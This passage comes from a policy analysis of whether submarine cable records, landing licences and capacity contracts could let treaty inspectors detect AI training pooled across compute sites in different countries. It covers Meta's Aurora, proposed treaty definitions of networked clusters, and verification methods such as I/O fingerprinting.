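These early records can change, though. Amazon's first Irish application put the landing around Castlefreke. In September 2026 Amazon asked the Irish planning commission which technical details it could settle after receiving permission, so even the approved file may not describe the finished cable exactly.

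### Why one owner is easier to question

Suppose an inspectorate wanted to know whether Meta was training a model across New Jersey and Denmark. On Aurora, the people who plan the network, run Meta's SLTE and schedule jobs on its chips would all work for Meta. On the hypothetical consortium cable, what those people know might be spread across seven companies: four carriers, a network operator, a wholesaler and the AI company.

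Cloud companies sometimes own cables that another company operates. Meta and Microsoft jointly own MAREA, but the Spanish cable company Telxius operates it, according to Converge Digest.

Governments can also attach conditions to a licence. To obtain one for the Havfrue cable, America Europe Connect 2 USA (2018) and the other licensees, including the Meta and Google subsidiaries, made written commitments to the US Department of Homeland Security on national security, law enforcement and public safety. When the FCC (2019) granted the licence, it warned that breaking the terms could lead to fines. A government that had joined an agreement on per-site caps could try to use licence conditions to make an owner keep records of traffic between its data centres and show them to inspectors.

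Cloud companies have reason to accept conditions, because they spend heavily on a cable before they know whether they can land it. Edge Cable Holdings USA applied in December 2024 for a licence for ORCA, another Meta cable. In April 2026 the FCC (2026) allowed the company to build and test the American part at its own risk. In May Team Telecom extended its initial review to the end of June (FCC, 2026), so even the first stage could take 18 months. Meta has asked for Aurora's licence by November, only three months after applying.

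Analysys Mason's *Submarine cables are fundamental to maintaining US tech leadership* (2026) identifies at least three cable projects (HKA, PLCN and BtoBE) that American companies abandoned in whole or in part after failing to get permits. It estimates the wasted investment at $500 million to $1 billion. That estimate may be too high, because the study was commissioned by the International Connectivity Coalition, which wants faster reviews. The abandoned projects still show that a licensing authority can stop a cable even at a late stage.

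This power is weaker after a cable opens. A government can revoke a licence, but it would be reluctant to cut off a cable that carries ordinary communications for millions of people. The FCC's power also doesn't extend to cables that land only outside the United States, such as Candle. The US government could still regulate Meta directly as an American company, which might be a simpler way to impose a per-site cap than using the licence.

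### Why one owner is harder to check

Independent evidence is scarcer when the same company owns and uses a cable. When an AI company leases a wavelength, the seller has records of the order and regular invoices. If Meta trained across Aurora, its engineers could give training updates priority over some other internal traffic. Synchronous training would need only about 8 per cent of one fibre pair, so if that pair were already lit, Meta wouldn't have to order equipment or lease anything.

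The company probably wouldn't have to file anything either. The licence would list the same owner and landing points as before, and the annual capacity report would show the same holdings. Total traffic might not even rise, because the company could postpone bulk copying to make room. If it later moved the work from a site in Denmark to one in Sweden, the submarine part of the route could stay the same. Google already moves computing jobs between its data centres, so a sudden change in traffic between two of its sites could be routine.

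The owners of Aurora's landing stations and Orange, Petal's landing partner, are independent of Meta. They might be able to confirm that their cable is working, how much electricity Meta's equipment uses in their buildings, or which land cables connect to it. Like the network operator in the earlier example, they would have no reason to know what the data are for.

Aurora will be an open cable, and Edge Cable Holdings USA has told the FCC that it could offer dark fibre to others. According to ServerNews' *Meta подала заявку на прокладку 497-Тбит/с интернет-кабеля Aurora между США и Данией* (2026), the company says this could support advanced data-centre services in the United States and abroad. Sales contracts would show who else uses the cable and how much fibre Meta has given up, but not what Meta does with the rest.

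Private ownership of a cable helps an inspector who can compel the company to open its records and has some way to tell whether they are complete. The company can produce an internal traffic log that omits a training run, and there may be no second copy to compare it with. Private ownership helps an outside researcher much less, because there is no contract with a carrier that might leak or appear in the carrier's accounts.

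### Companies that rent

AI developers that don't own cables usually leave more private records than cable owners do, but fewer public ones. How many records they leave depends on what they rent.

A developer building its own network, as OpenAI and Anthropic are doing, needs contracts for fibre or capacity on each route. Each seller knows at least where its own section starts and ends, and an inspector could compare the seller's records with the developer's. Few of these contracts are public. Firmus's commitment to APX East is known, but the names of EXA's customers for Meridian are not.

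A developer that rents chips at two sites from one cloud company may have no cable contract, because the cloud company carries the data over its own network. The developer would then appear in no cable record, but its bill might reveal the traffic, since cloud companies commonly charge for data that customers move between regions. At a hypothetical two cents per gigabyte, the 4.3 petabytes that each site sends in the 100-day low-communication run would cost about $86,000. Synchronous training would send 400 times as much and cost about $35 million per site. A large customer would probably negotiate a lower price or a flat fee, but the cloud company would still have reason to measure the traffic.

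The third possibility is for a developer to rent chips from different companies in different countries and connect them over a leased wavelength. This creates the most contracts, and each supplier keeps a copy of its own contract. But each chip supplier might see only a customer whose use is within the local cap, and the seller of the wavelength might not know what it connects. An inspector would need to combine the contracts, which is hard without already knowing the developer's name.

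### Whether cloud companies keep capacity for AI

EXA, which sells cable capacity, complains that cloud companies no longer share theirs. Blackman reported in October that EXA thinks the cloud companies are keeping it for their own AI projects.

Google's sale of six fibre pairs on each of its Pacific cables, Honomoana and Tabua, suggests the opposite, but it is unclear what share of each cable that is. Nigel Bayliff of Google told the January panel that the plan was "probably eight and eight". RCR Wireless News took this to mean eight pairs on each cable, which would give outsiders three-quarters of them. If Bayliff meant 16 pairs on each cable, split evenly between Google and others, six is 38 per cent. Both shares are larger than the quarter to a third that EXA says cloud companies used to put back on the market, though EXA's complaint is mainly about the Atlantic.

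Nico Roehrich of Meta would not say whether the company would use all the capacity on its new routes. He said Meta had six fibre pairs in production and had never imagined needing them all. He compared building large cables to insurance, because new ones take so long to build. That suggests another explanation for what EXA sees. A cloud company may keep spare pairs because it can't quickly replace them, even if it has no AI project ready to fill them.

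An outsider can check only part of EXA's claim. Licence files show who owns new cables, and sellers' announcements show some of the fibre pairs that are sold. TeleGeography estimates how much capacity content and cloud companies use, but not how much they have refused to sell. Companies' unpublished capacity reports to the FCC would be better evidence for cables that land in the United States, but they would not show whether the capacity a company kept was for AI.

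## What cable records can prove about joint training

A company's capacity report can show how much of a cable it has kept, but not what it has kept it for. An inspectorate enforcing a per-site cap would face the same difficulty if it suspected two compute sites in different countries of pooled training and had only cable records to go on. An argument for relying on those records would run as follows:

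1. Pooled training across a border needs a high-capacity link.
2. A high-capacity link across a border needs a cable.
3. Cables appear in public records.
4. Those records identify the sites at each end and the capacity holders.
5. The records therefore show whether the two sites are training together.

The conclusion would not follow even if the four statements before it were all true. They would establish that sites training together have a link, but sites can have a link without training together. The statements would also imply that two sites without a link are not training together, so cable records are better suited to refuting a suspicion of joint training than to confirming one. Even a refutation depends on how well each statement holds.

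### How well each statement holds

Synchronous pooled training needs a high-capacity link, but low-communication training does not. In the trillion-parameter example, the first took 1.6 terabits per second and the second took 4 gigabits per second. Companies may well prefer synchronous training today, since nobody appears to have published a low-communication run of a frontier model and a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips would want a proven method. But if inspectors began to treat high-capacity links as suspicious, companies would have a reason to switch to low-communication training.

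A terabit-per-second link across an ocean needs a cable, since satellites can't carry that much between two sites. Satellites could probably carry the 4 gigabits per second used in low-communication training, so it is less certain that this method needs a cable. Shipping disks would be too slow for training at either rate, because a one-day flight lasts as long as 8,640 ten-second steps, and sites in the original DiLoCo result trained alone for only 500 steps at a time.

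Public maps and licence files list nearly all commercial ocean cables. The links missing from these records mostly cross land borders and narrow straits, where two sites can come closest to operating as a single site. A government could order carriers to list their crossings, but carriers would resist publishing the list, so inspectors would probably receive it confidentially.

Cable records are much less useful for identifying compute sites and capacity holders. A licence file names a cable's owners and landing points, but may mention neither the compute site nor the company leasing capacity for it. Regulators hold more than they publish, and the FCC's route lists, capacity reports and planned reports on capacity contracts could connect some inland buildings and IRU holders with a cable. But these cover only cables that land in the United States and could still miss a sublease, and a foreign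 inspectorate would need the US government's cooperation to read them.

Neither a link between two sites nor the timing of its lease proves that the sites train models together. A company that leases several wavelengths between two sites just as it fills both with chips may plan to use them together, but a cloud company that opens two data centres and connects them to its network would look the same.

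Cable faults might offer better evidence. In a synchronous run, the chips at both sites stop when the link breaks, so electricity use should drop at both at about the same time. Inspectors who metered the sites could compare such drops with reports of cable faults. They might wait a long time, since 200 faults a year on some 600 cables is about one per cable every three years. A company could also avoid the stop by using a backup path or low-communication training, in which a site that lost its link would keep training alone for a while. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* lists tolerance of unstable connections among its aims.

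### Four cases

Suppose a company has its own cable and two sites, each within the cap, and has told the inspectorate where both sites are. The cable map and the landing licence show that the cable exists and who owns it, and the company's declaration supplies the addresses that the licence file lacks. Inspectors still don't know what the cable carries. They can ask for traffic and job logs from both sites, but the same company wrote both sets, so neither independently confirms the other.

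Suppose two firms each own one site and lease a 400-gigabit-per-second wavelength from a wholesaler to train a model together. That is enough for the trillion-parameter example if they exchange updates every ten steps. Neither firm appears in the public file on the cable. However, they have to agree who pays for the chips, who supplies the data and who owns the model, and their contract would be far better evidence than anything about the cable. Each firm also has its own logs and staff, so both would have to cooperate to hide the run.

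Two sites 30 kilometres apart, on either side of a land border, could be joined by leased dark fibre. No landing licence would cover the link, but the carrier's repair maps would show the fibre and its contract would name the customer. Inspectors who already knew about both sites would do better to measure traffic at the buildings than to search for the buried fibre.

A company can run low-communication training over ordinary internet service. Each site buys a 10-gigabit connection from a different provider, and the providers choose the route. Even a perfect registry of every cable owner, IRU holder and lessee would not list the company.

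| Case | Records of the cable | Records of the capacity holder | Records of the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own cable | Public map and landing licence | Landing licence | The company's traffic and job logs |
| Leased wavelength | Public map and landing licence | The wholesaler's private contract | Both firms' logs and their contract about the model |
| Short land link | The carrier's repair maps and perhaps digging permits | The carrier's private contract | Logs at the two sites |
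| Ordinary internet service | Public maps of possible cables, but no fixed route | The providers' records of their own capacity, which do not name the company | Logs at the two sites |

In all four cases, the evidence of use is at the compute sites or in private agreements about the model.

### How much a link should raise suspicion

Suppose that 90 per cent of site pairs that train together have a large link between them, and so do 80 per cent of pairs that don't. These numbers are invented, but the real ones may well be close together, because companies with enough chips to matter connect most of their large data centres anyway. Finding a link then multiplies the odds of pooled training by 90/80, or 1.125. An inspector who thought pooled training was 1 per cent likely before finding the link should now think it about 1.1 per cent likely.

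The same method gives the value of other findings. All the percentages in the table are hypothetical.

| Finding | Pairs that train together | Other pairs | Odds multiply by | A 1% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large link | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 1.1% |
| No large link, in complete records | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| No large link, in records that miss half of all links | 55% | 60% | 0.92 | 0.9% |
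| A lease of 1.6 terabits per second between exactly these two sites | 30% | 3% | 10 | 9% |

Finding no cable link between two sites changes the odds that they train jointly more than finding one does, but only if the records are nearly complete. If the records miss half of all links, finding none barely changes the odds. Gaps in the records do not affect how much a recorded link changes the odds, provided links are equally likely to be missing for pairs that train jointly and pairs that do not.

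The lease in the last row is much stronger evidence, because few companies would need that much capacity between two particular buildings for anything other than joint training. But such contracts rarely become public, and even after finding one, the inspector should still put the odds at about ten to one against the sites training together.

Inspectors also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a public map lists a cable because an analyst read its landing licence, the map adds no evidence beyond the licence.

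### How proposed agreements define linked sites

Recent proposals mostly avoid the problem by limiting something other than the chips at one site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a full draft treaty. They work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft bans any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as many. The limit applies to the whole run, so splitting it between two sites would not increase a company's allowance.

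The draft still has to say which chips belong together, because it requires any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are in the same physical location.
- They have more than 25 gigabits per second of total bandwidth between separate machines.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

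The low-communication example, at 4 gigabits per second, is well below the threshold of 25 gigabits per second. It would stay below even for a model six times as large. If the sites sent the same updates in short bursts at 80 gigabits per second, they would exceed the threshold.

The draft does not specify whether "bandwidth" means a link's capacity or its actual traffic. If it means capacity, a leased 100-gigabit wavelength joins two sites into one cluster even when it carries only 4 gigabits per second, and the contract for it would be enough proof. But two unrelated data centres with fast internet connections might also count as linked. If it means actual traffic, low-communication training falls below the numerical limit. The condition about performing workloads together has no minimum bandwidth, so it covers all four cases above, but inspectors could apply it only after finding out what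 the sites were doing.

The definition hardly matters for two sites with 90,000 chips each, because the draft would require a declaration and monitoring for each anyway. Scher and colleagues had much smaller groups of chips in mind when they chose 25 gigabits per second, a speed that internet connections outside data centres do not reach. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A hundred such groups would need about a week, if they lost no efficiency by working together. A model with 10 billion parameters is a hundredth the size of the one in the 4-gigabit example, so with the other settings unchanged, two groups would each have to send only 40 megabits per second. With a hundred groups, the bandwidth formula almost doubles that to about 80 megabits per second each, a speed that many home connections reach.

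Training across a hundred groups would probably produce a worse model, since quality began to slip at around 16 groups in Google's tests. The draft also forbids owners from networking small groups of chips into a larger cluster, limits the total memory of the chips in each unmonitored group, and restricts research into distributed training that would allow dangerous development outside monitored facilities. But the research restriction comes late for methods Google has already published.

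The draft does not mention submarine cables or landing licences. It lists eleven ways to find chips or bring them under monitoring, including sales records, satellite images, electricity use and whistleblowers, but not cable records. Each government that joined would have to submit a register of the chip clusters in its territory, including their "interconnects", and update it at least every 90 days. The interconnects might or might not include a link to another site.

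A link would also be a poor trigger for inspections under the draft's rules. A country could face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, each requiring credible information and the agreement of both the United States and China. Suppose a country has 1,000 pairs of sites, ten of which are training together, and one inspection can determine whether one pair is doing so. Inspecting 20 pairs at random would catch an average of 0.20 violating pairs. Choosing the 20 only from pairs with a large link would raise the average to 0.22, under the percentages assumed earlier.

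Other studies define what is to be verified by who controls the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats thousands of high-end chips under a single controller as one large cluster, "even if the chips are distributed over many locations". It sets no minimum bandwidth. This definition covers one company with two sites, however it connects them. It fits the two firms with a leased wavelength less well, because each firm controls only its own chips.

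Baker and colleagues propose six main forms of verification: security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things such as electricity use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Cable records are not among these and would fit best with the "less robust" supplements, which include satellite images and open-source information.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers whether inspectors could recognise large-scale training by the number of chips working on one job. It rates the idea's feasibility as low, because a government could in effect act as a single customer and split a large job into small ones that look harmless. Two sites training a model together could likewise declare each half as a separate run. An inspector would then want to know whether the two runs exchanged data,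 but a cable record would show only that they could have.

The same study discusses special network equipment that might help. If one group of chips stores a model's early layers and another stores the later layers, the equipment could let data flow forwards but not back. Users could still get answers from the model, but the chips couldn't train it in the usual way. Placed between two compute sites, the equipment would prevent them from exchanging updates over that link. It would have to be custom-made, and the study doesn't determine how easily an operator could fool it.

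### What the records are still good for

An inspectorate could require companies to declare every link between their compute sites, then check the declarations against cable maps, landing licences and capacity reports. A company that left out a cable it owned would have broken the rules whatever the cable carried. Inspectors would only have to prove that the declaration was false, which is much easier than proving that encrypted data were used for training.

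Scher and colleagues point out that arms-control treaties often begin with an inventory, and that under START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons. Checking a similar declaration of links seems to be the strongest use for cable records. It works best for company-owned cables, where an independent list of owners already exists. For leased wavelengths and internet service, inspectors would need the sellers' records before they could check the declaration.

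Cable records also give advance notice of new cables. EXA announced Meridian three years before its planned opening, and Amazon applied for permission in Ireland long before Fastnet could carry data. That gives governments time to attach record-keeping conditions to a landing permit. The notice is less useful for predicting training, because a synchronous run could fit on existing cables.

In a few places, the records could rule out heavy traffic. Suppose an AI site is on an island whose only cable has a design capacity of 1 terabit per second. The site could not exchange the 1.6 terabits per second in the synchronous example, and inspectors could establish this without visiting. They would have to check that nobody had since upgraded the terminal equipment. The company could also compress its updates or send them less often to stay within the cable's capacity. Few large AI sites are likely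 to be in such places, because companies want good connections to their users.

### What fuller licence files would add

Governments could fill some of the gaps in cable records by asking for more information when they license a cable. The most useful additions would be the names of capacity holders, the inland endpoints of the link and the amount of lit capacity between them.

A list of capacity holders would do the most to identify who can use a link. If it covered everyone with at least 100 gigabits per second, including customers of customers, it would name the AI company with the leased wavelength. A company could stay off the list by buying smaller amounts from several sellers. Publishing the list would also harm honest businesses, because competitors would see each seller's customers and rivals would see where each AI company was expanding. Filing the names confidentially with a regulator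 would avoid most of this harm, but outside researchers would learn nothing from them.

A record of inland endpoints would help connect a cable with a compute site. The FCC already collects the location of submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) but withholds it from the public. Its June 2026 draft also has a section on notifying the agency when addresses or coordinates change, which would help keep the record current. The case for secrecy is strong because, as Akin notes, whoever owns or operates SLTE can disrupt a cable or manipulate the data on it. Publishing only the nearest city would be safer, but it would not identify the site in a city with dozens of data centres. The SLTE may also be some distance from the compute site, so a complete record would have to include the land fibre between them.

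**Lit capacity** records would mainly help to refute a suspicion of joint training. If only 400 gigabits per second were lit between two endpoints, inspectors could rule out the synchronous example on that cable, but several terabits would show only that such a run was possible. Sellers would object that buyers could see how much capacity was unsold and bargain harder. An annual total for the whole cable would be less sensitive, but it would not show the capacity between two particular sites.

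None of these additions would support the claim that pooled training needs a high-capacity link, because that depends on training methods. Foreign inspectors would also need a way to see confidential files. The FCC's 2025 order deals with sharing capacity data among US federal agencies, so a treaty body would need a separate arrangement for access.

Fuller files would not show the purpose of encrypted traffic either, since training updates and backups look alike once encrypted. The size and timing of transfers might expose joint training by a careless company, since two sites that each send 500 gigabytes every 1,000 seconds are probably not answering users' questions. But Streaming DiLoCo turns those bursts into a steady flow, and a company could add dummy data to disguise any remaining pattern.

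Inspectors would have to get closer to the chips. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving certain missile factories but couldn't enter the factories. According to Scher and colleagues, similar monitoring around a data centre could provide clues from its electricity use, heat and network bandwidth. They think reasonable assurance would probably also require some combination of cameras, controls built into chips and inspectors on site.

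*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a check where a data centre connects to outside networks. A device there would capture all incoming and outgoing traffic, record the time, and calculate a hash of the data, a short code that changes if the data change. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for the traffic. If the AI company had described its updates as backups, it would have to produce backups that matched the hashes.

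A device at one declared site could expose a false account of the link, whichever cable carried the data. The device's design is still only schematic, and it does not cover finding undeclared chips. If the other site were secret, inspectors would still have to find it, and they could reasonably start with the company that sold the link.
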